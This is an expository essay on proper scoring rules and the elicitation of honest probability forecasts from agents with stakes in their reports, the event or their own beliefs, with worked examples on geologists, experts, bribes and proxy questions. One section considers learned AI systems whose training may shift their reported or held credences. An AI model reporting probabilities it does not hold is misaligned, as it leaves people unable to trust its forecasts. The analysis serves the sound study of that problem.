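# Truthful credence reporting by agents whose reward depends on their own beliefs

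## Credences, reports and the reward for an honest forecast

Belief elicitation means asking an agent how probable something is and rewarding the answer so that the agent does best by reporting its real opinion. The meteorological statistician Glenn Brier published the first reward formula of this kind in 1950. Economists now use such formulas in experiments, philosophers use them to argue about what rational belief requires, and engineers use them to train models.

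All of this depends on a short proof about an agent that cares only about the payment for its forecast. Many agents also have a stake in the event, in what they say about it, or in the belief itself. A geologist who owns shares in an oil company gains if the well produces oil. A consultant who sounds sure keeps her clients. Some patients feel better believing that an operation will go well, however it turns out. The question is whether asking such agents for forecasts and paying for them can still reveal what they believe.

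### Credence and evidence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a person who is 70% sure of having switched off the gas has a credence of 0.7 that the gas is off (*Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011). Economists tend to prefer a definition based on choice. In Healy's lecture slides, *ExpEcon Methods*, an agent with a credence of 0.3 in an event is indifferent between receiving a prize if the event happens and having a 30% chance of the same prize.

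Credences are supposed to follow evidence, and the standard way to update them is conditioning. The geologist's case shows how this works, with invented numbers. Before any survey, she thinks that one site in five of this kind has oil, so her prior, the credence she starts from, is 0.2. She runs a seismic test that gives a favourable reading at 60% of the sites with oil and 35% of the dry ones. Out of 100 such sites, 20 have oil, and 12 of those give a favourable reading. The other 80 are dry, and 28 of those also give a favourable reading. Her site's reading is favourable, so it is one of 40 such sites, 12 of which have oil, and her new credence in oil is 12/40, or 0.3. In general, conditioning sets the new credence in a hypothesis to the old credence in the hypothesis and the evidence together, divided by the old credence in the evidence.

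So the evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but the geologist may hold a different credence and report yet another. We call the credence the evidence supports p, the credence the agent holds q, and the probability it reports r. In the simplest case, all three are 0.3. A prior is stable if the agent's rewards cannot alter it. If the geologist starts from a stable prior and conditions on the evidence, q depends on the evidence regardless of what she would gain by believing otherwise.

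### The quadratic score

A scoring rule is a payment that depends on the report and on what happens. Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The quadratic score pays

1 − (x − r)²

so that a report of 0.3 earns 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 if there is oil and 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 if there is none. The agent does not know which payment it will get, and weighs the two by its own credence:

expected score = q[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − q)[1 − r²]

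Multiplying out and collecting the terms gives

expected score = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²

The report r appears only in the last term, −(r − q)². This term is zero when r = q and negative otherwise, so the agent does best by reporting its credence. With q = 0.3, the whole expression is 0.79 − (r − 0.3)², which peaks at 0.79 when r = 0.3. Healy gets the same result by setting the derivative with respect to r to zero.

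A scoring rule is proper if the expected payment is highest when the report equals the credence, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected payment. Economists call a method of eliciting and paying for reports incentive compatible when a truthful report is the agent's best choice. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014) point out in their survey of elicitation methods, *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, that the first incentive-compatible scoring rules came about twenty years before mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies incentive compatibility in general.

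A payment rule can fail the test even if it seems to reward being close to the truth. The linear score, for example, pays r if the event happens and 1 − r if it does not. For an agent with a credence of 0.3, the expected payment is 0.7 − 0.4r, so the best report is 0. The best report is also 0 for every other credence below one half, and it is 1 for every credence above one half. The table gives the figures for a credence of 0.3.

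| Report r | Quadratic score if the event happens | Quadratic score if it does not | Expected quadratic score | Expected linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The peak in the fourth column is fairly flat. Reporting 0.4 instead of 0.3 lowers the agent's expected payment by 0.01, when the payment can reach 1. Any other interest worth slightly more than that is enough to move the report by 0.1. A different formula would not help much. Schlag and colleagues prove, under a mild smoothness condition, that any other proper rule with the same range of payments gives a weaker incentive to tell the truth than the quadratic score does near at least one credence. Healy has a related result that, among rules confined to that range, the quadratic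 score makes the weakest incentive at any credence as strong as possible. Larger payments would sharpen the peak, but they create a separate problem, discussed below under risk.

### A convex curve and its tangents

When the agent reports truthfully, the squared term is zero and the expected honest score is G(q) = 1 − q(1 − q). Plotted against the credence q, G is U-shaped, with a value of 1 when q is 0 or 1 and a minimum of 0.75 when q is 0.5.

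For a fixed report, the expected payment is a straight line in the credence q, because it is an average of two fixed amounts weighted by q and 1 − q. The line for the report 0.3 falls from 0.91 at q = 0 to 0.51 at q = 1. It touches the bowl at q = 0.3, at a height of 0.79, and lies below the bowl everywhere else. Each possible report has its own line, and an agent picks the report whose line is highest at its own credence. The quadratic score is proper because the highest line at q always belongs to the report q.

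Every proper scoring rule has this shape. The statistician Leonard J. Savage set out the idea in 1971, building on a note by John McCarthy from 1956, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, gave it a rigorous and more general form. For a yes-or-no event, their theorem says that a scoring rule S(r, x) is proper exactly when there is a convex function G, with slope G′, such that

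S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)

S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r)

The theorem excludes some irregular rules with infinite payments. Setting G(r) = 1 − r(1 − r), whose slope is 2r − 1, gives the quadratic score again. At r = 0.3 the slope is −0.4, and the two payments are 0.79 − 0.28 = 0.51 and 0.79 + 0.12 = 0.91, as before.

The theorem holds in one direction because a tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so when payments are built from tangents, no report has a higher expected score than the truthful one. It holds in the other direction because, under a proper rule, the expected honest score at each credence is the highest of a family of straight lines, and the upper edge of such a family is always convex. Strict convexity corresponds to strict propriety.

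There are therefore as many proper scoring rules as there are convex functions. The best-known alternative is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the actual outcome; its G is q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q). Sign conventions differ across the literature. Gneiting and Raftery treat a score as a reward to maximise, while most later work, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), treats it as a penalty to minimise.

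The bowl also shows a higher expected score for an agent that is certain (1) than for one that is wholly undecided (0.75). This does no harm while the agent's credence is fixed, since an agent at q = 0.3 can only choose among the values of the lines at q = 0.3. An agent that could also choose its credence would have a reason to become certain.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof has to assume that the agent values only the score, values a unit of score equally in every outcome, cannot affect whether the event happens, and has a credence in the event that does not depend on the payment. Textbooks do not always state all four premises.

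Savage discussed the gap between his theorem and practice in the last section of his 1971 paper. Sono's Japanese commentary, *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (2006), goes through that section paragraph by paragraph and quotes it at length. On the first premise, Savage observed that a professional expert has reasons "to appear worthy, as opposed to simply being worthy" of being kept on and promoted. He thought this complication affected every use of scoring rules with professional experts. An expert who expects her employer to remember confident forecasts, for example, cares about more than her score.

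The second premise fails most often because the agent is risk averse. Schlag and colleagues explicitly state the usual assumption that the agent is risk neutral, meaning that it cares about the average payment and not about the spread. Suppose instead that the agent has no other wealth and that its satisfaction is proportional to the square root of the payment. A direct calculation then gives a best report of about 0.35 when its credence is 0.3. The agent accepts a slightly lower expected payment because reporting closer to one half narrows the gap between the two possible payments.

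Savage saw that larger payments make the expert think harder but also make her report depend more on her attitude to money. He hoped that small or even symbolic payments would be enough. *Eliciting beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2013) studied the distortion in theory and by experiment. According to Schlag and colleagues, it proved that smaller payments reduce the distortion only if the agent's relative risk aversion (its reluctance to gamble a given fraction of its wealth) rises with wealth. If relative risk aversion falls with wealth, smaller payments increase the distortion. The agent with the square-root utility has constant relative risk aversion, so it reports 0.35 whether the top prize is one pound or a thousand.

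A better remedy is to pay in lottery tickets, with the score setting the chance of winning one fixed prize. An agent that prefers the prize to nothing wants that chance to be as high as possible, whatever its attitude to risk. But as Healy stresses, the agent has to combine its own credence with the lottery's stated odds as if both were probabilities of the same sort. The tickets also don't help if the prize is worth more to the agent in one outcome than in the other, a problem known as state-dependent utility.

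Schlag and colleagues make the third premise explicit by assuming that the outcome is independent of the report. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) is entirely about cases where that assumption fails.

The fourth premise is usually left unstated because it is built into the algebra, which varies r and holds q constant. An agent with a credence of 0.3 compares what it would earn by reporting 0.2 or 0.4, but not what it would earn by believing 0.2 or 0.4. Savage touched on a breach of this premise. He remarked that people find it hard to pin down their own probabilities, that vagueness is a major obstacle, and that those who had experimented with scoring rules generally felt that frequent practice helped. If so, the payment affects the credence as well as the report. This is harmless when it only makes a vague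 opinion more precise, but it can be a problem when the payment rewards one opinion more than another.

### How a belief gets into the reward

Belief can enter the reward by five routes, and each of them breaks at least one of the premises.

- Through the report: someone rewards what the agent says, over and above the score, as when a firm promotes the geologist who sounds sure.
- Through a stake: the agent gains or loses by the event itself, and Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, show that such outside interests can affect the probabilities an expert gives.
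- Through the credence: the agent is better off for holding one belief than another, whatever it says and whatever happens, like the patient who takes comfort in expecting a good result.
- Through the chance of the event: the forecast makes the event more or less probable, as in the case that Oesterheld and colleagues describe of a newspaper's AI that predicts a bank run to readers who have money in the bank.
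- Through the choice of action: someone acts on the forecast, and the action settles which outcomes anyone gets to see, as when a low report on the well means that nobody drills and nobody learns whether the geologist was right.

An extra payment for the report, or a stake combined with risk aversion, distorts the report r but can leave the credence q unchanged. A reward for the credence distorts q itself, and the agent may then sincerely report the distorted credence. With the last two routes, the report affects the world, and an agent that knows this has a reason to choose its report for its effects.

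### Truthful and accurate

A report is truthful if it equals the credence the agent holds, r = q. A credence is accurate if it equals what the evidence supports, q = p. The proof is only about truthfulness. Schlag and colleagues say that "truth plays no role" in their survey, because an experimenter who wants to know what a subject believes does not need that belief corrected.

Suppose two geologists study sites where the evidence supports 0.3, and both report 0.6. One misread the survey and really holds 0.6. Her colleague read it correctly, holds 0.3, and wants the company to drill. The first is truthful and inaccurate; the second has an accurate credence and lies about it. Judged by the evidence, the expected score of any report is

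1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

which has no q in it. Over many such sites both geologists will average about 0.70, where a report of 0.3 would have averaged 0.79. The shortfall depends on r − p, which is the sum of the misreport, r − q, and the mistaken belief, q − p. A record of scores shows the sum and cannot show how it divides. To separate the two geologists, someone would need evidence about q from another source, such as the bets they make on their own account.

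An inaccurate expert can still be useful. Savage imagined a "perfect fool", an expert who always gives a very small probability to what actually happens and to nothing else. Her clients could learn as much from her as from someone omniscient, provided they never adopted her opinions as their own. She might also be perfectly truthful, reporting exactly what she believes.

### When training sets the report

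So far the agent has had a credence first and then chosen a report. A learned agent, whose behaviour and any credences it has come from training on data or reward, need not work in that order. Statisticians have long used scoring rules to build forecasters as well as to elicit forecasts from them. Gneiting and Raftery describe a method that computes the average score on the data for each model in a family and keeps the model that scores best. If the family contains the true distribution, the chosen model approaches it as the amount of data grows. Language models are also trained with a scoring rule, since their cross-entropy loss is, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, the logarithmic score with its sign reversed.

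The same formula plays a different role in training. The score gives the geologist a reason to say what she already thinks, whereas a training algorithm uses it to adjust the system's parameters until the outputs score better. Both the report and anything inside the system that plays the part of a credence depend on those parameters, so training can alter either or both.

Suppose that the reward in training slightly favours high forecasts, and that the system comes to answer 0.4 on questions where the evidence supports 0.3. Its credence may still be 0.3, and it may have learned to add 0.1 when it reports. Alternatively, its credence may have become 0.4, and it reports it unchanged. It is also possible that both its credence and its way of reporting have shifted. The system is untruthful in the first case and truthful but inaccurate in the second, yet it gives the same answers to these questions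 in both. The fourth premise is therefore the least secure for a learned agent, because the purpose of training is to change the system.

A learned agent may not have credences at all. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that one can ascribe explicit beliefs to an AI model, so that its reports can count as honest or dishonest. Savage's earlier account of choosing between experts does not require such beliefs. It treats an expert as "a mechanism, possibly with human components, generating numbers" that a client uses in place of her own probabilities. A client who just wants good forecasts needs only an r close to p. But someone who wants to know whether the system is truthful needs a q that exists apart from r, and some way of finding out what it is.

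## Rewards that depend on the report or on the event

Suppose the geologist's credence stays at 0.3 whatever anyone pays her. She may still report a different number, either because she gains from what she says or because a payment is worth more to her if there is oil than if there is none. These two motives can produce the same report, but they need different remedies.

### A bonus for a higher report

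Suppose that the oil company likes good news and pays the geologist a bonus of 0.2r on top of the quadratic score. The calculation that follows is an illustration made up for this example and not a published result. Her expected payment is

1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)² + 0.2r

The slope of this expression with respect to r is −2(r − q) + 0.2, which is zero when

r = q + 0.1

If her credence is 0.3, she reports 0.4. Reporting 0.3 would earn her an expected score of 0.79 and a bonus of 0.06, for a total of 0.85. Reporting 0.4 lowers the expected score to 0.78 but raises the bonus to 0.08, for a total of 0.86. She reports 0.1 above her credence whenever it is 0.9 or lower, and reports 1 when it is higher.

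A reader who knows about the bonus can subtract 0.1 from the report to recover the forecaster's credence, unless the report is 1, which could come from any credence between 0.9 and 1. But the reader usually doesn't know how much the forecaster gains by sounding hopeful.

Paying more for accuracy brings her report closer to her belief. If the company multiplies the score by m and leaves the bonus alone, the slope becomes −2m(r − q) + 0.2 and the best report is q + 0.1/m. With m = 10 she reports 0.31, and with m = 100 she reports 0.301, but no finite m brings her all the way back to 0.3. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, explain that the outside interest is always stronger than the score close enough to the agent's true belief, because the interest has a constant slope while the slope of the expected score shrinks to zero at that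 belief.

A different smooth scoring rule would not change this. For a rule built from a convex curve G, the slope of the expected score is (q − r)G″(r), where G″ measures how sharply the curve bends. The quadratic score has G″ = 2 everywhere. A rule with the same range of payments whose curve bends more sharply around 0.3 would reduce the distortion there but increase it near some other credence, by the result of Schlag and colleagues.

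### Experts who care about the decision

Forecasters often care about what someone will do with the forecast, and seldom receive a bonus written as a formula. In the main example of Wüthrich and colleagues, a city asks n climate scientists how likely an extreme weather event is within five years, and uses the average answer to decide how much to spend on flood barriers. One scientist has ties to a construction company and gains from every extra dollar the city spends. Another owns property that would lose value if the barriers were built.

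Let B be the city's budget for paying the experts, and let s be how much spending rises as the average report goes from 0 to 1. Let C be the sum of the absolute values of the experts' interests, where an expert's interest is their gain or loss per dollar of spending.

The bonus calculation already gives the form of the result. Suppose that the city pays each expert by a quadratic score with a top payment of B/n. An expert who gains c per dollar of spending has, in effect, a bonus of (cs/n)r, because one report among n moves spending by only s/n. Dividing the rate of the bonus by twice the size of the score, as before, gives a misreport of cs/(2B). If all the interests point the same way, the misreports together move the city's spending by

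Cs²/(2Bn)

The slope s counts twice because a steeper decision rule makes misreporting more rewarding and also makes each misreport do more damage.

Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no other way of paying experts and using their reports can do much better in the worst case. Under any such mechanism, some beliefs and interests make the decision miss its target by at least C/B times the decision's sensitivity, apart from a constant factor and a correction that vanishes for small interests. Sensitivity measures how fast the intended decision varies with the experts' beliefs, and it is zero only if the decision ignores them. For the city, the sensitivity is about s²/n. The paper also gives a payment rule that comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit for a family of piecewise-linear decisions. The rule concentrates the incentives where the decision responds most to the reports, by bending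 G most sharply there.

Decisions with a threshold are much more exposed to misreporting. Suppose a city will build a bridge only if the forecast probability of staying within budget is at least 0.8. Wüthrich and colleagues show that the worst-case error is then at least a sixteenth of the jump in the decision, no matter how small the experts' interests are or how much money is available to pay them.

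For a given C, the bound falls as n rises, so the city could lower it by asking more experts, without spending more. This helps when only a few of the experts have an interest. C is a total across experts, so if each new expert has as large an interest as the others, C grows in proportion to n and the bound stays the same. Wüthrich and colleagues add that spreading a fixed budget over more experts gives each of them less reason to work at the forecast.

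If the experts' interest comes from a bribe, the city can do better, because the briber has to pay for it. Suppose the city will spend 30 million dollars plus another million for each percentage point of the average forecast, and has 5 million dollars to pay 20 experts. A construction company that earns 5% of the spending promises the experts a total of 0.1% of whatever the city spends, divided equally. Under the payment rule that Wüthrich and colleagues propose, each expert's best response is to raise the report by 0.3 percentage points. That adds 300,000 dollars to the spending and 15,000 dollars to the company's profit. But the bribe costs the company at least 30,000 dollars, because it must pay the experts 0.1% of the 30 million that the city would have spent anyway. A larger bribe raises the cost at least as fast as the gain, so the company does best to offer nothing.

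Wüthrich and colleagues calculate that a budget of 5 million dollars is enough to deter this company with 20 experts. With 100 experts, 1 million would be enough, but with only one expert the city would need 100 million. The result depends on the form of the bribe, because a company that paid only on spending above the first 30 million could still profit when the honest forecasts were low.

### A stake in the event

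Now suppose that the geologist's only extra reward comes from shares that will gain K if the well produces oil. If another pound is worth the same to her in both outcomes, the shares add qK to her expected reward. That amount does not depend on r, so her best report is still q, however much she hopes for oil. Tsakas (2025) makes the general point in *Belief identification by proxy* that adding a constant to the agent's utility in one outcome does not affect the belief that its choices reveal.

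A stake does distort the report if it changes what money is worth. Let γ₁ be the value to the agent of an extra unit of payment if the event happens, and γ₀ its value if the event does not happen. The agent then maximises

γ₁q[1 − (1 − r)²] + γ₀(1 − q)[1 − r²]

The slope with respect to r is 2γ₁q(1 − r) − 2γ₀(1 − q)r. Setting it to zero gives

r = γ₁q / (γ₁q + γ₀(1 − q))

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that the agent reports are the odds it believes, multiplied by γ₁/γ₀.

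| γ₁/γ₀ | Report if the credence is 0.1 | Report if the credence is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

An agent who wants an event to happen can still report a lower probability than she believes. Suppose that finding oil would make the geologist four times as rich, and that her satisfaction is proportional to the square root of her wealth. An extra pound is then worth half as much to her if there is oil, so she reports about 0.18. The low report insures her against a dry well, because it earns her more if there is no oil.

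The ratio of 81 comes from an example in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022), adapted from a case that Savage and the game theorist Robert Aumann discussed in letters. A man is paralysed by Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disease. His wife's credence that he will recover within a year is 10%. Money is worth far more to her if he recovers and they can spend it together. She will therefore pay at most 10,000 dollars for a policy that pays 100,000 if he stays paralysed, and an insurer who ignored this difference in the value of money would conclude that she thought recovery 90% likely. She would also report 90% under a quadratic score. The figures are deliberately extreme, but a ratio of about 1.6 is enough to make someone with a credence of 0.3 report 0.4, as the bonus did.

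Multiplying the score by m doesn't help here as it did with the bonus, because it multiplies both terms of the expression above and so leaves the best report unchanged. Larger payments would change the wife's report only if they were large enough to change what money is worth to her. Another proper scoring rule wouldn't help either, because she chooses exactly as a person with a credence of 0.9 and no stake would.

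### Why choices cannot separate belief from utility

An observer who sees only the report of 0.9 cannot tell who made it. It could come from someone with a credence of 0.9 who values money equally in both outcomes, from someone with a credence of 0.5 and a ratio of 9, or from the wife.

Offering her more bets would not reveal her credence. To find the value of a bet to her, we multiply her credence in each outcome by the utility of what she would receive in it, then add the results. If we raise her credence in an outcome and lower the utilities in that outcome in proportion, every term in the sum stays the same. A complete record of her choices between bets is therefore compatible with any credence strictly between 0 and 1. Economists call this the identification problem.

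Therefore, no payment scheme made up of such bets can be incentive compatible for everyone. Tsakas considers two people who have the same preferences between bets but different credences, say 0.1 and 0.9. For both to report truthfully, the first must prefer the payments for reporting 0.1, and the second must prefer those for reporting 0.9. Since they rank all bets alike, at least one will misreport.

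Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler (1988) worked out how outside interests affect elicitation, and Edi Karni and Zvi Safra (1995) addressed the same subject in *The Impossibility of Experimental Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities*. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, cites both papers for the conclusion that scoring rules reveal beliefs only if one adds assumptions about utility. The usual assumption is that money is worth the same in every outcome. This assumption picks out one credence from all those that fit the choices, which for the wife is 0.9.

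Some decision theorists see no problem in that, because they treat a credence as a parameter in a model of someone's choices. Every version of the model predicts the same bets, and on their view there is no further "actual" belief that the parameter could fail to match. Savage, however, told Aumann that the problem was serious, but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

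Tsakas objects that people want to know beliefs for reasons other than predicting bets. Suppose the husband's employer will extend his contract only if his chance of recovering is above 80%, and relies on his wife's opinion to judge this. The employer will extend the contract if they believe her credence is 0.9, but not if they know it is 0.1.

The example shows why someone might want the number 0.1, but it does not refute the sceptic, who can reply that the employer needs to know what the medical evidence supports and is using the wife only as a source. The disagreement matters more for truthfulness, because if choices are the only basis for assigning the wife a credence, she has no particular credence for her report to match until someone adopts a convention about what money is worth to her.

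### Asking about a proxy

Tsakas's main remedy is to ask the wife about a different event, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the husband is eligible for a trial of a new drug. His wife knows that he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and a 50% chance of a placebo, but she doesn't know which he received. She cares a great deal about whether he recovers, but for a given outcome, she doesn't care which treatment he had. The method has four steps.

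1. Ask her how probable it is that he had the drug, supposing that he recovers. Pay for the answer with a quadratic score, but only if he does recover. She says 0.80. All the possible payments now fall in the same outcome, so γ₁ multiplies every one of them and has no effect on her best report.
2. Ask her the same question, supposing that he stays paralysed, and pay only if he does. She says 0.40.
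3. Find the credence in recovery that reconciles these answers with the known 50% chance that he had the drug. If that credence is c, then 0.80c + 0.40(1 − c) = 0.50, so c = 0.25.
4. Remove the effect of the drug. The probability that he had the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, and the probability that he had the placebo is 0.50. Her credence in recovery given the placebo is 0.05/0.50 = 0.10, which is what she believed before anyone mentioned a trial.

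The method needs four conditions. The wife must have no stake in the proxy once the outcome is known. Some part of the proxy, here the placebo, must leave her credence as it would have been without the trial. She must accept the announced 50%. She must also think the drug makes a difference, because if her two answers were the same, the third step would have no unique solution.

A researcher can use her choices to test only the last condition, and that test assumes the first holds. The other conditions can't be tested this way, so they have to be plausible. Tsakas compares the method with instrumental variables in econometrics, where a researcher replaces an assumption that is hard to defend with one about a carefully chosen variable. For example, if the husband knows about the trial, a placebo effect might improve his chances and violate the second condition. The researcher could then ask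 about a gene that half of all men carry and that is correlated with recovery.

Tsakas also describes how to build a proxy when none is available. The researcher collects predictions from several doctors and puts a green ball in an urn for each prediction of recovery and a red ball for each prediction of paralysis. The researcher then adds equal numbers of meaningless green and red balls and draws one ball at random. If it is green, the researcher tells the wife so, and also tells her what share of the green balls stand for real predictions. The researcher then asks her how probable it is that this ball stands for a real prediction, first supposing that her husband recovers and then supposing that he does not.

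The proxy deals with her stake in the event, but she could still have an interest in the final figure. If the employer will use that figure and she can do the arithmetic, she can raise the calculated credence in recovery from 0.10 to 0.20 by answering 0.70 instead of 0.80 to the first question. She is then in the same position as the climate scientist with ties to a construction company.

Karni and Jean-Yves Jaffray proposed other remedies in 1999. The credence their mechanisms elicit approaches the true one as the payments become arbitrarily large, which makes them very expensive to use. Another remedy, Robin Hanson's insurance game, described below, relies on a prior that everyone knows.

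### One extra choice

Tsakas (2021) aims only to find out whether someone has misreported, and in which direction. Suppose an experimenter asks a Democrat how likely her party's candidate is to win an election, and pays her in lottery tickets for a $10,000 prize, with the number of tickets set by a scoring rule. The experimenter then offers her a choice between two coin tosses. In the "risky" toss, heads brings her the prize and a $10,000 donation from the experimenter to the candidate's campaign, and tails brings neither. In the "hedging" toss, heads brings only the prize and tails brings only the donation.

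The campaign has an even chance of the donation in both cases, so her choice cannot affect the election. All she decides is whether the prize comes together with the donation. Let v₁ be the value of the prize to her if her candidate wins, and v₀ its value if the candidate loses. The donation raises her credence in a win from q to some higher figure q′. The prize is therefore worth q′v₁ + (1 − q′)v₀ to her with the donation and qv₁ + (1 − q)v₀ without it, and the difference is

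(q′ − q)(v₁ − v₀)

She prefers the risky toss if v₁ is greater than v₀, which by the earlier formula, with v₁ and v₀ in place of γ₁ and γ₀, is exactly when she reports more than she believes. If she prefers the hedging toss, she has reported less than she believes, and if she is indifferent, her report was truthful. The experimenter doesn't need to know how much the donation helps, only that she thinks it helps. Tsakas warns that the action must not matter to her in any other way. For example, an author who disapproves of lobbying would be a poor subject for a test in which someone puts in a word with the editor.

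This test can miss a reward for the report itself. Tsakas mentions "cheerleading", in which partisans use their answers to express support, as one reason people misreport. A partisan who values the prize equally in both outcomes but enjoys saying that her side will win would be indifferent between the two tosses and would still overstate her credence, like the geologist with the bonus. A partisan whose hopes had changed her beliefs would also be indifferent, but she would be reporting her actual credence, so the test would give the right result.

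### People with no stake

Both of Tsakas's methods assume that people with no stake report truthfully. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this with students in a laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh. A computer chose a red or a blue urn at random, and each student reported the probability that it was red. The students knew this probability, which was 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8, so a truthful report just repeated the number on the screen. A quadratic score paid them in lottery tickets for an 8-dollar prize, which should remove the effect of risk aversion. Each student did this ten times and also made further guesses after seeing balls drawn from the urn.

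All the students read that giving their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of the prize. One group of 60 also saw the chances that each guess would give them. When a student in that group moved the slider to 30%, for instance, the screen showed a 51% chance of the prize if the urn was red and a 91% chance if it was blue. Another group of 60 got only the advice.

| | Saw the numbers | Did not see the numbers |
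|---|---|---|
| False reports, all odds | 41.5% | 21.7% |
| False reports, odds of 0.5 | 24.6% | 23.7% |
| False reports, odds other than 0.5 | 52.8% | 20.3% |

Telling people exactly how the scoring rule rewarded them made them less truthful. The errors in the first group's false reports were large, averaging 0.167. When the odds were not even, 54% of the false reports lay between the true probability and one half, and 33% between the true probability and the nearer end of the scale.

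The flat peak of the quadratic score helps to explain this. A student who knows that the probability of red is 0.3 but reports 0.4 raises the chance of the prize from 51% to 64% if the urn is red, and lowers it from 91% to 84% if the urn is blue. That looks like a good trade, although it reduces the overall chance by one percentage point. One student wrote afterwards that sticking to 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. Danz and colleagues measured attitudes to risk separately and found that they did not predict who misreported.

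Results from three more groups support this explanation. A tool that calculated the overall chance of winning reduced false reports at uneven odds from 52.8% to 39.8%. Among students who learned the numbers gradually, from feedback after each round, false reports across all odds rose from 21.7% at the start to 34.2% at the end. A verbal description of the payment rule without numbers did little harm, with 24.5% false reports. The result does not depend on lottery tickets. With a quadratic score paid in money, Danz and colleagues found 39.2% false reports among people who saw the numbers and 25.6% among those who did not.

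Errors of this kind can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which men had been more confident than women of beating the others in their group. Without the numbers, men again rated their chance of coming first higher than women with the same performance did, by 15 percentage points. With the numbers, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant, because the men's reports had moved towards the centre.

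They also matter for the proxy method, which combines two reports and can magnify an error in either. If the wife's first answer drifts from 0.80 to 0.70, as many of the students' answers did, her inferred credence doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, even though she isn't trying to mislead anyone.

A report of 0.4 from someone whose evidence supports 0.3 is weak evidence of a hidden interest, because people also move their reports towards the centre when they have nothing to gain from it. Among the students who saw the numbers, 28% of all reports at uneven odds moved this way. An experimenter who controls the odds can separate the two causes by also asking about an event with a probability of 0.7. The pull towards the centre lowers that report, while a bonus of 0.2r raises it to 0.8.

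## Rewards that depend on the credence itself

Bonuses and shares can change what the geologist reports, but her credence stays at 0.3. She may also care about the credence itself. Suppose she found the site herself, and the months of waiting for the drill are easier if she thinks oil is more likely. She then benefits from having a higher credence, whatever she tells the company and whether or not there is oil.

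### Utility from beliefs

In standard economic theory, people get utility from what happens, and probabilities only weight the possible outcomes. Game theory similarly assumed that players' payoffs depend only on what everyone does. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) credits Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti with pioneering a framework without that assumption in *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (1989). In a psychological game, payoffs can depend directly on beliefs. For example, a passenger who hates disappointing people may feel guilty or content about the same tip, depending on how much she thinks the taxi driver expected.

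Andrew Caplin and John Leahy applied the idea to feelings about an uncertain future in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (2001). People feel anxiety, fear, hope and suspense now because of what they believe about the future. In *Wishful Thinking* (2019), Caplin and Leahy trace this view to the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who thought people care about the future only because anticipating it affects them now. They also cite a 1987 model by George Loewenstein, which explains why someone might bring a painful appointment forward to shorten the dread, or put off a treat to enjoy looking forward to it.

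Let v(q) be the reward that an agent gets from holding the credence q. For the hopeful geologist, v rises with q, while for a patient who dreads a complication, v falls as the complication seems more likely. If the belief is about the agent's own ability, v may reflect self-image. For someone who can't bear being undecided, or whose employer pays for conviction and can tell when it is sincere, v is high near both 0 and 1.

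### A credence the agent cannot choose

Suppose first that the evidence fixes q and the agent can do nothing about it. Its expected reward is

v(q) + 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²

v(q), like the expected gain from the geologist's shares, does not depend on r, so the best report is still q, whatever the size or shape of v. This holds for any strictly proper scoring rule. A patient with a credence of 0.3 in a complication may be very afraid of it, but reporting 0.1 would lower her expected score by 0.04 without reducing her fear.

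Truthful reporting also remains optimal when the agent can be disappointed. Bad news may hurt more if the agent had expected good news. The reward then depends on both the credence q and the outcome, but still not on the report r.

The result depends on two conditions. First, the feeling must not change what the payment is worth in one outcome relative to the other, because that would distort the report just as a stake in the outcome does. Second, making the report must not change the belief. The result fails for someone who can make herself more hopeful through what she reports, because she gains from the report itself.

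### A credence that follows the reward

Now suppose that the reward can influence q. Some process settles the agent's credence, and the agent then reports it truthfully, because by that stage it cannot change q. The outcomes still occur with probability p, so the average score is 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². The following derivation is worked out for this example and not taken from a published source. The credence that brings the agent the most is the one that maximises

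v(q) + 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The slope with respect to q is v′(q) − 2(q − p), which is zero when

q = p + v′(q)/2

This gives a maximum if the slope of v rises by less than 2 per unit of credence and the solution lies between 0 and 1. For the geologist, let v(q) = 0.2q. Then v′ is 0.2 everywhere and q = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so she both believes and reports 0.4.

| Credence held and reported | Reward from the belief | Average score when p = 0.3 | Total |
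|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.7900 | 0.8500 |
| 0.31 | 0.062 | 0.7899 | 0.8519 |
| 0.35 | 0.070 | 0.7875 | 0.8575 |
| 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.7800 | 0.8600 |
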